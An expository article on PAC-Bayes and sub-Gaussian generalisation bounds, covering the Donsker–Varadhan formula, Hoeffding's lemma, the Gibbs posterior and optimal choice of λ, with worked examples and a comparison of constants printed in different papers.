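# Sub-Gaussian Losses in PAC-Bayes and Mutual-Information Generalisation Bounds

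## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and where does the exponential moment come from?

PAC-Bayes bounds limit how far the expected error of a learned predictor on new data can exceed its average error on the training data. They apply to randomised predictors, where the learning method produces a probability distribution over predictors and each prediction uses one drawn at random from it. A PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability over the training data. The user can calculate every term in it except the logarithm of an exponential moment, which depends on the unknown distribution of the data. A common way to control this term is to assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that its fluctuations around the mean have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The same assumption supports a related family of bounds stated in terms of mutual information.

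PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Shawe-Taylor and Williamson gave such a guarantee for a Bayesian-style method in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997), and McAllester proved the first bounds called PAC-Bayesian in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). Olivier Catoni's 2003 preprint contained a version with a free parameter λ. Alquier uses this version as the first example for newcomers in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024), and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still states it in much the same form.

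### The learning problem

For a spam filter, an example z is an email with its correct label, and the training sample S consists of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A parameter θ specifies one predictor from a set the user chose beforehand. The loss ℓ(θ,z) measures how badly predictor θ does on example z; for a classifier, it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk r(θ) is the average loss over the training sample.

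For a predictor fixed in advance, r(θ) is an average of independent terms whose expectation is R(θ), and textbook inequalities show that the two are probably close. That argument fails for a predictor selected using the data because, as Catoni (2007) points out in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, its risk is no longer the expectation of its empirical risk, and its empirical risk is no longer a sum of independent variables. For example, if a user tries many filters and keeps the one with the fewest training mistakes, some of its success is probably luck.

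Suppose, for example, that we have M = 4 classifiers and n = 100 training examples. Classifiers A, B, C and D make 10, 12, 20 and 50 mistakes on the training sample, so their empirical risks are 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.50.

The prior π is a probability distribution over the predictors that the user fixes before seeing the sample. Here it is uniform, with weight 1/M on each classifier. The posterior ρ is any distribution over the predictors, and the user may choose it after seeing the sample. It could put all its weight on A or divide it between A and B. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, stress that the prior is an analytical device that the learning algorithm need not use, and that the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. The prior need not reflect anyone's beliefs either, since a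 poor choice loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the expected log density ratio under ρ:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)).

The divergence KL(ρ‖π) is zero when ρ = π, positive otherwise, and infinite if ρ gives weight to predictors that have zero probability under π. With a uniform prior on M classifiers, it equals ln M minus the entropy of ρ. It is ln M for a posterior concentrated on a single classifier and ln(M/k) for one spread evenly over k classifiers. With a million classifiers, choosing one gives a divergence of 13.8, while spreading the posterior evenly over ten thousand that perform about equally well gives 4.6. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, makes the same observation about posteriors spread over exponentially many models with similar error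 rates, and offers it as one reason a randomised choice can have a better guarantee than a deterministic one.

The bound is on E_ρ R, the average risk over draws from the posterior ρ. This differs from the risk of a single draw and from the risk of a predictor that combines all the draws by averaging or voting. When the loss is convex in the prediction, the averaged predictor has risk at most E_ρ R, so the bound applies to it too. For binary classification, Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) recall in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that the majority vote has risk at most twice E_ρ R.

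### From the finite class to the Donsker–Varadhan formula

Fix a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. For each θ, the quantity exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) is large when the training sample understates the risk of θ. Average it over the prior and call the result Z:

Z(S) = E_π exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))).

For M classifiers under a uniform prior, Z(S) is a sum of M positive terms divided by M, so no single term can exceed M·Z(S). Taking logarithms gives, for every θ,

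λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) ≤ ln M + ln Z(S).

Whichever classifier the user selects using the data, its generalisation gap R(θ) − r(θ) is at most (ln M + ln Z(S))/λ. The ln M term accounts for the selection and equals the KL divergence of a point mass from the uniform prior, while ln Z(S) is the same for every selection. A general PAC-Bayes bound extends this to arbitrary posteriors and arbitrary classes of predictors. The proof can no longer rely on bounding a single term by the whole sum, because a single predictor may have prior probability zero.

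The Donsker–Varadhan variational formula does this. For any function h of θ such that E_π exp(h) is finite,

ln E_π exp(h) = sup over ρ of { E_ρ h − KL(ρ‖π) }.

Alquier traces the finite case of the formula to an exercise in Solomon Kullback's 1959 book and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) instead attributes the formula to a 1902 theorem by J. Willard Gibbs.

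The proof takes a few lines. Let π_h be the distribution with density exp(h)/E_π exp(h) relative to π, that is, the prior reweighted towards predictors with large h. For any ρ with finite divergence from π, the definition of the density gives

ln(dρ/dπ_h) = ln(dρ/dπ) − h + ln E_π exp(h).

Taking the expectation under ρ turns this into

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ h + ln E_π exp(h).

A KL divergence is never negative. (This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.) The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, and rearranging gives

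E_ρ h ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π exp(h).

If h is bounded, setting ρ = π_h turns the inequality into an equality, so the supremum equals the left-hand side of the formula. Alquier states the lemma only for bounded h, but an unbounded loss can make h unbounded. The version in *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) covers this case because it requires only that E_π exp(h) be finite. The maximum may not exist under this weaker condition, but the PAC-Bayes bound needs only the inequality.

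### The general bound

Put h(θ) = λ(R(θ) − r(θ)). Then E_π exp(h) is Z(S), and the inequality becomes

λ(E_ρ R − E_ρ r) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z(S).

This statement holds for every sample, not just with high probability, and for every posterior, including one chosen by looking at the sample. But Z(S) contains the unknown risks, so we next replace it with its expectation over samples.

That expectation is E_S E_π exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))), with the average over the prior inside and the average over the data outside. The prior is the same for every sample and the exponential is positive, so Tonelli's theorem allows the two averages to change places:

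E_S Z(S) = E_π E_S exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))).

In the new order, θ stays fixed while the sample varies. The empirical risk is once more an average of independent terms with mean R(θ), which is the situation that selecting θ from the data had destroyed. Define the exponential-moment term as the logarithm of this number:

Ψ(λ,n) = ln E_π E_S exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))).

Markov's inequality finishes the proof. A non-negative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its own mean with probability at most δ. Applied to Z(S), this means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

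ln Z(S) ≤ Ψ(λ,n) + ln(1/δ).

Substituting and dividing by λ gives the general bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for all ρ at once,

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ,n)]/λ.

Germain and colleagues prove the theorem this way and credit it to *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2015). Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin describe their theorem as a simple variant of a result of Catoni's.

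The bound holds for all ρ at once, so a user can try any number of posteriors on the same data and report the best without further correction. The proof applies Markov's inequality once, to a random variable, Z(S), that does not depend on ρ. The inequality therefore holds for every posterior outside a single set of bad samples, which has probability at most δ. Catoni expresses this by placing the supremum over posteriors inside the expectation over samples. Z(S) does depend on λ, so the theorem as stated requires λ to be chosen beforehand.

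Rivasplata and colleagues show that the change of measure and Markov's inequality still hold when the prior depends on the sample, but the exchange of averages does not. For example, suppose the prior and posterior are both a point mass on the classifier that makes the fewest training mistakes. The divergence is then zero, but the exponential moment becomes the expectation of exp(λ(R − r)) for a classifier selected from the data, and bounding that is the same problem we started with. Rivasplata and colleagues conclude that the three usual assumptions of PAC-Bayes theory (a prior fixed in advance, a bounded loss and independent, identically distributed examples) serve only to control the exponential moment. They also derive bounds with data-dependent priors by controlling the moment in other ways, for instance through the stability of the prior under changes to the sample.

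### What the user can and cannot compute

In the example, take δ = 0.05 and λ = 20, and let the posterior be a point mass on classifier A. The empirical term is 0.10, the divergence is ln 4 = 1.39 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. The bound is then

R(A) ≤ 0.32 + Ψ/20.

For larger classes the first two terms take more work, but we can still compute or estimate them. Random draws from the posterior give an estimate of E_ρ r, and the KL divergence has a closed form for many pairs of distributions, including two Gaussians. We cannot compute Ψ from the data, because it depends on the true risks R(θ) and on the distribution of r(θ) over all possible samples. We also cannot drop it, because it is never negative. For each fixed θ, R(θ) − r(θ) has mean zero, so by Jensen's inequality the expectation of its exponential is at least 1.

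How large it is depends on the data distribution. Suppose that all four classifiers had the same true risk p. Under the 0–1 loss each example contributes independently, and the expectation can be written down exactly:

Ψ = λp + n ln(1 − p + p·exp(−λ/n)).

With n = 100 and λ = 20, this is 0.17 if p = 0.1 and 0.50 if p = 0.5. After division by λ, it adds 0.009 to the bound in the first case and 0.025 in the second, and either amount would be harmless.

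If the loss is not restricted to 0 and 1, a class might contain a single predictor whose loss is 1,000,000 on one example in a million and zero on the rest. Its risk is 1, but about 9,999 in 10,000 samples of 100 examples will miss the large loss and give an empirical risk of zero. For λ = 20, Ψ is almost exactly 20, so Ψ/λ is almost exactly 1, the entire risk. The bound is still correct, but a user who had seen only those training losses could not tell this predictor from a perfect one. Some assumption about the loss must exclude or at least limit such cases. For bounded losses, the range alone gives an upper limit on Ψ that is quadratic in λ, and sub-Gaussian losses satisfy a limit of the same form.

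### The Gibbs posterior

For fixed λ, the terms ln(1/δ) and Ψ are the same for every posterior. The posterior that makes the bound smallest is therefore the one that minimises

E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/λ.

Multiplying by −λ turns this into the problem of maximising E_ρ(−λr) − KL(ρ‖π), which is the right-hand side of the Donsker–Varadhan formula with h = −λr. For a non-negative loss the maximum exists, and the proof above identifies the distribution that attains it:

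ρ̂_λ(θ) ∝ π(θ)·exp(−λ r(θ)).

This is the Gibbs posterior. Its density relative to the prior falls exponentially with the number of training mistakes. The four classifiers have the following weights.

| Classifier | Empirical risk | Prior | Gibbs, λ = 2 | Gibbs, λ = 20 | Gibbs, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.310 | 0.554 | 0.881 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.371 | 0.119 |
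| C | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.075 | 0.000 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At λ = 20, the Gibbs posterior has an average empirical risk of 0.115, slightly higher than A's, but its divergence from the prior is 0.50, compared with 1.39 for the point mass on A. The sum E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/λ is 0.140 for the Gibbs posterior, 0.169 for the point mass on A and 0.230 for the prior. Adding the confidence term gives a bound of 0.29 + Ψ/20 for the Gibbs posterior and 0.32 + Ψ/20 for the point mass on A.

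An identity in the paper by Alquier and colleagues gives the exact penalty for using any other posterior:

E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(1/λ) ln E_π exp(−λr) + KL(ρ‖ρ̂_λ)/λ.

Only the last term depends on ρ, so within any family of distributions, the one with the smallest divergence from ρ̂_λ also has the smallest bound. This is useful when the Gibbs posterior is hard to work with directly. For a large model, its normalising constant is usually intractable and sampling from it can be too slow, so people look for the best approximation within a simpler family such as the Gaussians.

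McAllester proved a bound with the complexity term under a square root and no λ, and showed that for a finite class some Gibbs distribution minimises this bound too. As Germain and colleagues note, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = n, because exp(−λr(θ)) is then the likelihood of the whole sample.

λ is called an inverse temperature, a term from statistical mechanics. A physical system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), in suitable units. In the Gibbs posterior, the empirical risk replaces E and λ replaces 1/T. When λ is close to zero, the temperature is high and the posterior hardly differs from the prior. As λ grows, the temperature falls and the posterior concentrates on the classifiers with the fewest training mistakes. With the uniform prior, only classifier A keeps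 any weight in the limit. Catoni takes the analogy further and works with a free energy, −(1/λ) ln E exp(−λr), where E now denotes the expectation over both prior and sample.

Ψ does not depend on ρ, so a user who has fixed λ can find the best posterior without knowing anything about Ψ. But they need an upper bound on Ψ to compute a numerical bound on that posterior's risk.

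## Why does Hoeffding's lemma give a quadratic in λ?

Ψ(λ,n) averages over predictors drawn from the prior and over samples. When the examples are independent, we can bound it using the loss of one predictor on one example. For a loss with a known range, the bound comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which dates from *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963). By this lemma, the logarithm of a centred bounded variable's exponential moment is at most a quadratic in λ.

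### The cumulant generating function

Let X be a real random variable, such as the loss of a fixed predictor on a randomly drawn example. Its cumulant generating function is

G(t) = ln E exp(t(X − EX)).

The exponent of Ψ is λ times the average of R(θ) − ℓ(θ,z) over the n examples, so the relevant value of t is −λ/n. In the example with four classifiers, where n = 100 and λ = 20, t is −0.2.

At t = 0 the exponential equals 1, so G(0) = ln 1 = 0. The slope is

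G′(t) = E[(X − EX)·exp(t(X − EX))] / E exp(t(X − EX)),

which at t = 0 reduces to E(X − EX) = 0. The graph of G therefore touches the horizontal axis at the origin, and its Taylor expansion begins with the term in t². The coefficient of that term is half the variance of X, so for small t

G(t) ≈ Var(X)·t²/2.

This holds for any distribution whose exponential moments are finite near zero, and it explains why a quadratic appears. But a guarantee requires an inequality at the particular t in use, and the user does not know the variance. Hoeffding's lemma gives an inequality that holds for every t and replaces the variance with a number that depends only on the range of X.

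Some authors define the log moment generating function without centring X, as Kakade does in the lecture notes *The Moment Method; Convex Duality; and Large/Medium/Small Deviations*. This adds t·EX to the function and EX to its slope, but doesn't change the second derivative, which is what the proof bounds.

### Proof of the lemma

**Hoeffding's lemma.** If a ≤ X ≤ b with probability 1, then for every real t,

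G(t) ≤ t²(b − a)²/8.

The first step is to differentiate G′ once more. Because X is bounded, we may differentiate inside the expectation. Writing Y = X − EX, we get

G″(t) = E[Y²·exp(tY)]/E exp(tY) − (E[Y·exp(tY)]/E exp(tY))².

Both ratios are averages in which the outcome Y has weight exp(tY)/E exp(tY). These weights are positive and average to 1, so they define a new probability distribution. It is the original distribution tilted towards large values of X if t is positive and towards small values if t is negative. (The Gibbs posterior is obtained from the prior in the same way.) Under the tilted distribution, the first ratio is the mean of Y² and the second is the mean of Y, so G″(t) is the variance of Y. Since Y is X minus a constant, G″(t) is also the variance of X under the tilted distribution.

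Next we bound this variance without knowing the distribution. Tilting changes the probabilities of outcomes but cannot create new ones, so X still lies between a and b. Let m = (a + b)/2 be the midpoint. The variance of a variable is its mean squared distance from its own mean, and its mean squared distance from any other point is at least as large. Since X is never further than (b − a)/2 from m,

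Var_t(X) ≤ E_t(X − m)² ≤ (b − a)²/4,

where the subscript t marks the tilted distribution. This bound on the variance is known as Popoviciu's inequality, and *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023) lists it next to Hoeffding's lemma among its tools.

So G″(t) ≤ (b − a)²/4 for every t. For positive t, integrating once from G′(0) = 0 gives G′(t) ≤ t(b − a)²/4, and integrating again from G(0) = 0 gives G(t) ≤ t²(b − a)²/8. For negative t, the same bound follows by applying this result to −X, whose range has the same width. Kakade gives the same argument, but the last line there prints the function's derivative instead of the function.

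The 8 in the denominator is thus a 4 from the variance of a bounded variable times a 2 from integrating twice.

The proof bounds the variance under every tilt because tilting can raise the variance above its original value. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.09. Tilting with t = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 multiplies the weight of 1 by nine relative to that of 0. The two outcomes become equally likely, and the variance rises to 0.25, the largest possible on [0,1].

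### The convexity proof

Hoeffding's 1963 argument uses the convexity of the exponential function instead. Between a and b, the graph of exp(tx) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

exp(tx) ≤ [(b − x)/(b − a)]·exp(ta) + [(x − a)/(b − a)]·exp(tb).

If we substitute X for x and take expectations, the right-hand side depends on X only through its mean. It equals the exponential moment of a variable that has the same mean but takes only the values a and b. This two-point variable therefore has the largest exponential moment of all variables on [a,b] with that mean.

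Let p = (EX − a)/(b − a) be the position of the mean within the interval, and let u = t(b − a). Then

G(t) ≤ −pu + ln(1 − p + p·exp(u)).

For a 0–1 loss this is an equality, and with u = −λ/n it is the per-example version of the exact formula for Ψ used earlier for classifiers with a common risk p. The second derivative of the right-hand side with respect to u is τ(1 − τ), where

τ = p·exp(u)/(1 − p + p·exp(u)).

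Since τ lies between 0 and 1, τ(1 − τ) is at most 1/4, and Taylor's theorem again gives the bound u²/8 = t²(b − a)²/8. The quantity τ is the probability of the upper endpoint b after tilting, so both proofs bound the same kind of variance.

*Improved Hoeffding's Lemma and Hoeffding's Tail Bounds* (2020) follows this route for positive t and takes the location of the mean into account. If p is at most 1/2, τ passes through 1/2 as u grows, so the constant 1/4 is still needed. If p is above 1/2, τ starts above 1/2 and moves further away, so the smaller constant p(1 − p) suffices.

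The choice of proof is partly a matter of taste. The course notes *Concentration inequalities* include both, and describe the convexity proof as easy to follow but not very insightful and the tilting proof as slightly more insightful. An advantage of the tilting proof here is that it also explains the Gaussian case below.

### How close is the bound?

Let X be the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Then X − EX is ±1/2 with equal probability, and

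G(t) = ln[(exp(t/2) + exp(−t/2))/2] = ln cosh(t/2).

The lemma gives t²/8. The table compares the two and adds the tilted variance, which is the second derivative of G.

| t | Exact value, ln cosh(t/2) | Hoeffding's bound, t²/8 | Tilted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00499 | 0.00500 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.1201 | 0.125 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 1.325 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 4.307 | 12.5 | 0.00005 |

At t = 0.2, the size of λ/n in our example, the bound is nearly exact. It becomes loose for large t because a strong tilt puts almost all the probability on one outcome, leaving almost no variance, while the proof still uses the maximum variance of 1/4. The exact function eventually grows like t/2, because the cumulant generating function of a bounded variable grows at most linearly.

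The fair coin also shows that no constant smaller than 1/8 works for all variables on [0,1], since ln cosh(t/2) approaches t²/8 as t goes to zero. A tighter bound therefore needs information about the variable beyond its range. For a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.1, the exact value at t = −0.2 is 0.0017, about a third of the bound.

### Sub-Gaussian variables

The rest of the PAC-Bayes argument never uses the fact that X is bounded. It uses only the conclusion of Hoeffding's lemma, so we can take that conclusion as a definition. A random variable X is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

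ln E exp(t(X − EX)) ≤ σ²t²/2 for every real t.

Hoeffding's lemma states that a variable confined to [a,b] is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy (b − a)²/4. The proxy is 1/4 for the 0–1 loss and C²/4 for a loss between 0 and C.

The name "sub-Gaussian" comes from the normal, or Gaussian, distribution, for which the inequality is an equality. Tilting a normal distribution with variance σ² by exp(tX) shifts its mean by tσ² and leaves its variance unchanged. So G″(t) = σ² for every t, and integrating twice gives G(t) = σ²t²/2. A variable is sub-Gaussian if its exponential moments are no larger than those of some normal variable with the same mean. It can be unbounded, as a normal variable is.

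If σ² is a valid proxy, so is any larger number, and papers differ on whether "the" proxy means the smallest one. The proxy is always at least as large as the true variance and can be much larger. Multiplying a loss by c multiplies its proxy by c², so changing the units of the loss from euros to cents multiplies the proxy by 10,000. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) uses the term "variance proxy", while Germain and colleagues use "variance factor".

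There is an equivalent condition on tails. For positive s and t, Markov's inequality applied to exp(t(X − EX)) gives

P(X − EX ≥ s) ≤ exp(σ²t²/2 − ts).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = s/σ², where it equals exp(−s²/(2σ²)). The lower tail satisfies the same inequality, so

P(|X − EX| ≥ s) ≤ 2·exp(−s²/(2σ²)).

Conversely, a variable whose tails shrink this fast is sub-Gaussian. The tail bound limits each even moment of X, and these moments limit the power series of the exponential. Alquier states the equivalence in terms of tails that vanish as fast as a Gaussian's. However, if we derive a tail bound from σ² and then recover a variance proxy from that bound, the result can be several times the original σ². Tails are therefore convenient for checking whether a loss is sub-Gaussian, but a PAC-Bayes bound requires a value for σ², which is better obtained directly from the exponential moment.

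For the average of n independent copies of X, the one-sided version becomes P(average − EX ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2σ²)). With σ² = (b − a)²/4, the bound is exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²), usually called Hoeffding's inequality. Bentkus (2004) recounts in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that Hoeffding's bounds for sums of bounded variables were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of the theorems.

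### From one example to n

Now fix a predictor θ and suppose that its loss ℓ(θ,z) is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ². The generalisation gap is an average over the sample,

R(θ) − r(θ) = (1/n)·Σᵢ (R(θ) − ℓ(θ,zᵢ)),

so its exponential is a product with one factor for each example:

exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) = Πᵢ exp((λ/n)(R(θ) − ℓ(θ,zᵢ))).

The examples are independent and θ does not depend on them, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. Each factor is the exponential moment of a single loss at t = −λ/n. By the definition of sub-Gaussian, its logarithm is at most (λ/n)²σ²/2. Adding up n of these gives

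ln E_S exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) ≤ n·(λ/n)²σ²/2 = λ²σ²/(2n).

If the same σ² works for every θ, the expectation over the sample is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n)) for every predictor. Its average over the prior cannot be larger, so

Ψ(λ,n) ≤ λ²σ²/(2n).

The condition need not hold for every θ, because Ψ involves only an average over the prior. Alquier and colleagues therefore state their "Hoeffding assumption" for that average. The derivation also uses only negative t, because an upper bound on the risk concerns samples whose losses are too small.

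The factor 1/n appears because the bound on G is quadratic. Each of the n examples enters with weight λ/n, so its contribution scales as λ²/n², and the total scales as λ²/n. If G had a nonzero slope c at zero, each example would contribute about cλ/n to the exponent, and the total would be about cλ regardless of the sample size. Centring the loss at its mean makes the slope at zero vanish, which removes this linear term.

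Independence is just as important. If the sample were n copies of one random example, the gap would be R(θ) − ℓ(θ,z₁), and the same assumption would give only λ²σ²/2. The examples need not share a distribution, though. If the loss on example i has proxy σᵢ², and R(θ) is the average of the n expected losses, the bound becomes λ²/(2n²) times the sum of the σᵢ².

Let K = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) be the complexity term. Substituting the quadratic into the general PAC-Bayes bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once,

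E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + K/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The user has to supply a valid σ², but every other term on the right is now computable. For the four classifiers, σ² = 1/4, n = 100 and λ = 20, so Ψ ≤ 0.50 and the last term of the bound is 0.025. The risk bound is 0.34 for classifier A and 0.31 for the Gibbs posterior. The exact Ψ was 0.50 when every classifier had risk 0.5 and 0.17 when every classifier had risk 0.1, so the lemma's bound on Ψ is almost tight in the first case and about three times too large in the second.

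The lemma also applies to a predictor whose loss is 1,000,000 on one example in a million and 0 on the other examples. This loss is bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian, but its range gives a variance proxy of 2.5 × 10¹¹. With n = 100 and λ = 20, the last term of the bound is 25 billion, while the predictor's risk is 1, so the bound is true but useless.

### Reconciling the constants in print

Papers give different versions of the last term. Some of the differences come from notation, some from a loose step in a proof, and one from a misprint. The table compares the term Ψ/λ in each source's bound with the value that the derivation above gives under the same assumption.

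| Source | Assumption on the loss | Term as printed | Term from the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alquier, first bound | between 0 and C | λC²/(8n) | λC²/(8n) |
| Germain and colleagues, bounded case | between a and b | λ(b − a)²/(2n) | λ(b − a)²/(8n) |
| Germain and colleagues, sub-Gaussian case | variance factor s² | λs²/(2n) | λs²/(2n) |
| Alquier and colleagues | 0 or 1 | λ/(2n) | λ/(8n) |
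| Alquier, sub-Gaussian theorem | exponential moment at most exp(Ct²) | λC²/n | λC/n |

For any fixed θ, the centred loss R(θ) − ℓ(θ,z) lies between R(θ) − b and R(θ) − a, an interval of width b − a. The interval's location is unknown because R(θ) is unknown, but Hoeffding's lemma depends only on its width. In their appendix, Germain and colleagues apply the lemma to the bounded case with the wider interval from a − b to b − a. This doubles the width and so quadruples its square, which turns the 8 in the lemma's denominator into a 2.

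Their bound is still valid, because it only overstates Ψ, but it can be much looser than necessary. In an experiment on synthetic regression data, they cropped the loss to the interval from 1 to 4 and computed this bound with λ = n. They report values from 6.4 with ten training examples to 5.8 with a million. With a range of 3 and λ = n, the printed term equals 4.5 at every sample size, whereas the lemma gives 1.125. Correcting the constant alone would lower these values to about 3.0 and 2.4.

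Alquier and colleagues have the same factor of four in their lemma for the 0–1 loss, and their proof only cites results from a textbook on concentration inequalities. In the same appendix, they apply Hoeffding's inequality with the constant 8 for the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the 0–1 loss.

The looser constant also arises from a proof by symmetrisation, which *Concentration inequalities* mentions as an alternative. Let X′ be an independent copy of X. By Jensen's inequality, replacing EX with X′ can only increase the exponential moment:

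E exp(t(X − EX)) ≤ E exp(t(X − X′)).

X − X′ and X′ − X have the same distribution, so the right-hand side equals E cosh(t(X − X′)). Since cosh(x) ≤ exp(x²/2) and |X − X′| ≤ b − a, this expectation is at most exp(t²(b − a)²/2). The proof is short and needs no derivatives, but it gives a variance proxy of (b − a)², four times the one from Hoeffding's lemma.

The last row of the table is a misprint. For unbounded losses, Alquier calls a variable sub-Gaussian with constant C if its centred exponential moment is at most exp(Ct²), so C corresponds to σ²/2. With n examples and |t| = λ/n, the exponent is n·C·(λ/n)² = λ²C/n, and dividing by λ gives λC/n. The theorem has λC²/n instead, perhaps carried over from the bounded case, where C is the upper bound on the loss and is correctly squared.

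The C² in the printed term has the wrong units. C is already in squared units of loss, so C² is in fourth powers, while the other constants in the table are in squares. Unlike the factor of four, this mistake can make the bound too small. For the 0–1 loss, C = 1/8, so the printed term is λ/(64n), but the proof supports only λ/(8n). When C is greater than 1, the printed term is larger than necessary, so the bound still holds but is looser.

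## Which λ is best, and how does the bound depend on n and σ²?

For a sub-Gaussian loss, the PAC-Bayes bound limits the generalisation gap E_ρ R − E_ρ r to

K/λ + λσ²/(2n).

As λ grows, K/λ falls and λσ²/(2n) rises, so the best λ balances the two terms. Papers often leave λ free. For example, *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) has a corollary for sub-Gaussian losses that holds for any λ > 0, and the monograph *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) states the bound with a free parameter β in place of λ. We can find the best λ by treating K as a known number. But K usually depends on the data through the posterior, and *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) identifies this dependence as the obstacle to using that λ in the proof.

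### The best λ

The derivative of the sum with respect to λ is −K/λ² + σ²/(2n), which is zero at

λ* = √(2nK)/σ.

At this value K/λ and λσ²/(2n) both equal σ√(K/(2n)), and the bound becomes

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + σ√(2K/n).

We can also see this without calculus. The product of the two terms is Kσ²/(2n) for every λ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal.

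For a single predictor fixed in advance, the KL divergence is zero and K = ln(1/δ), so the gap is at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). We get the same bound by setting the tail bound exp(−nε²/(2σ²)) equal to δ and solving for ε. Selecting a predictor therefore increases the square-root bound only through the KL divergence.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* generalises this minimisation to any convex function ψ that bounds the cumulant generating function. The smallest value of (y + ψ(t))/t over positive t is the inverse of ψ's convex conjugate, evaluated at y, where the conjugate at s is the largest value of st − ψ(t) over t. In the sub-Gaussian case, t = λ/n, y = K/n and ψ(t) = σ²t²/2. The conjugate is then s²/(2σ²) and its inverse is √(2σ²y), which gives the square-root bound √(2σ²K/n) again.

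K is known in advance if the user selects one predictor from a finite class of M under a uniform prior, because then K = ln(M/δ). Alquier works through this case for a loss between 0 and C. The best λ is √(8n ln(M/δ))/C, and the gap is at most C√(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). A union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of M separate bounds, gives the same result. For the four classifiers, with n = 100 and δ = 0.05, K is 4.38 and the best λ is 59. Replacing the earlier value of 20 with 59 lowers the risk bound for classifier A from 0.34 to 0.25.

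### How the gap depends on n, σ and K

With K fixed, four times as much data halves the bound on the gap. Bringing the bound down to a target ε takes n = 2σ²K/ε² examples. Doubling σ doubles the bound, so the same guarantee then requires four times as many examples. Doubling K multiplies the bound by only √2.

The best λ is proportional to √n/σ. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), where λ controls a randomised policy for choosing experiments, likewise recommends a larger λ when the empirical estimate is reliable and a smaller λ when it is more variable.

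Multiplying the loss by c also multiplies σ, the risks and the gap by c, and it divides the best λ by c. The product λr(θ) therefore stays the same, and so does the Gibbs posterior, as it should when only the units have changed. Because λ has the inverse units of the loss, a rule that sets λ from n alone gives different results in different units.

The √n scaling still holds under some dependence between examples. For data from a Markov chain, in which each example may depend on the previous one, *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) gives a λ of order √(n·KL) and a gap of order √(KL/(nγ)). Here γ measures how quickly the chain's dependence on its past fades, and a smaller γ has the same effect on the gap as a smaller n.

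### A worked example

Take a classifier with the 0–1 loss, so that σ = 1/2, and let n = 10,000, KL(ρ‖π) = 50 and δ = 0.05. Then K = 50 + 3.0 ≈ 53.0. The best λ is

√(2 × 10,000 × 53.0)/0.5 ≈ 2,059,

and the gap is at most 0.5 × √(2 × 53.0/10,000) ≈ 0.0515. If the posterior has an average training error of 0.10, its risk is at most about 0.15. The table shows what other values of λ would give for the same posterior.

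| λ | K/λ | λσ²/(2n) | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (√n) | 0.530 | 0.001 | 0.531 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.065 |
| 2,059 (best) | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.0515 |
| 4,000 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 (n) | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.130 |

With 40,000 examples and the same K, the best limit would be 0.026. A limit of 0.01 would take about 265,000 examples. Higher confidence has a much smaller effect. At the original sample size, reducing δ a hundredfold to 0.0005 raises K to 57.6 and the best limit only to 0.054.

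Alquier remarks that it may look odd for λ to depend on δ, and suggests leaving the confidence term out when choosing λ. In this example, that gives λ = 2,000 and raises the bound on the gap by about 0.00002.

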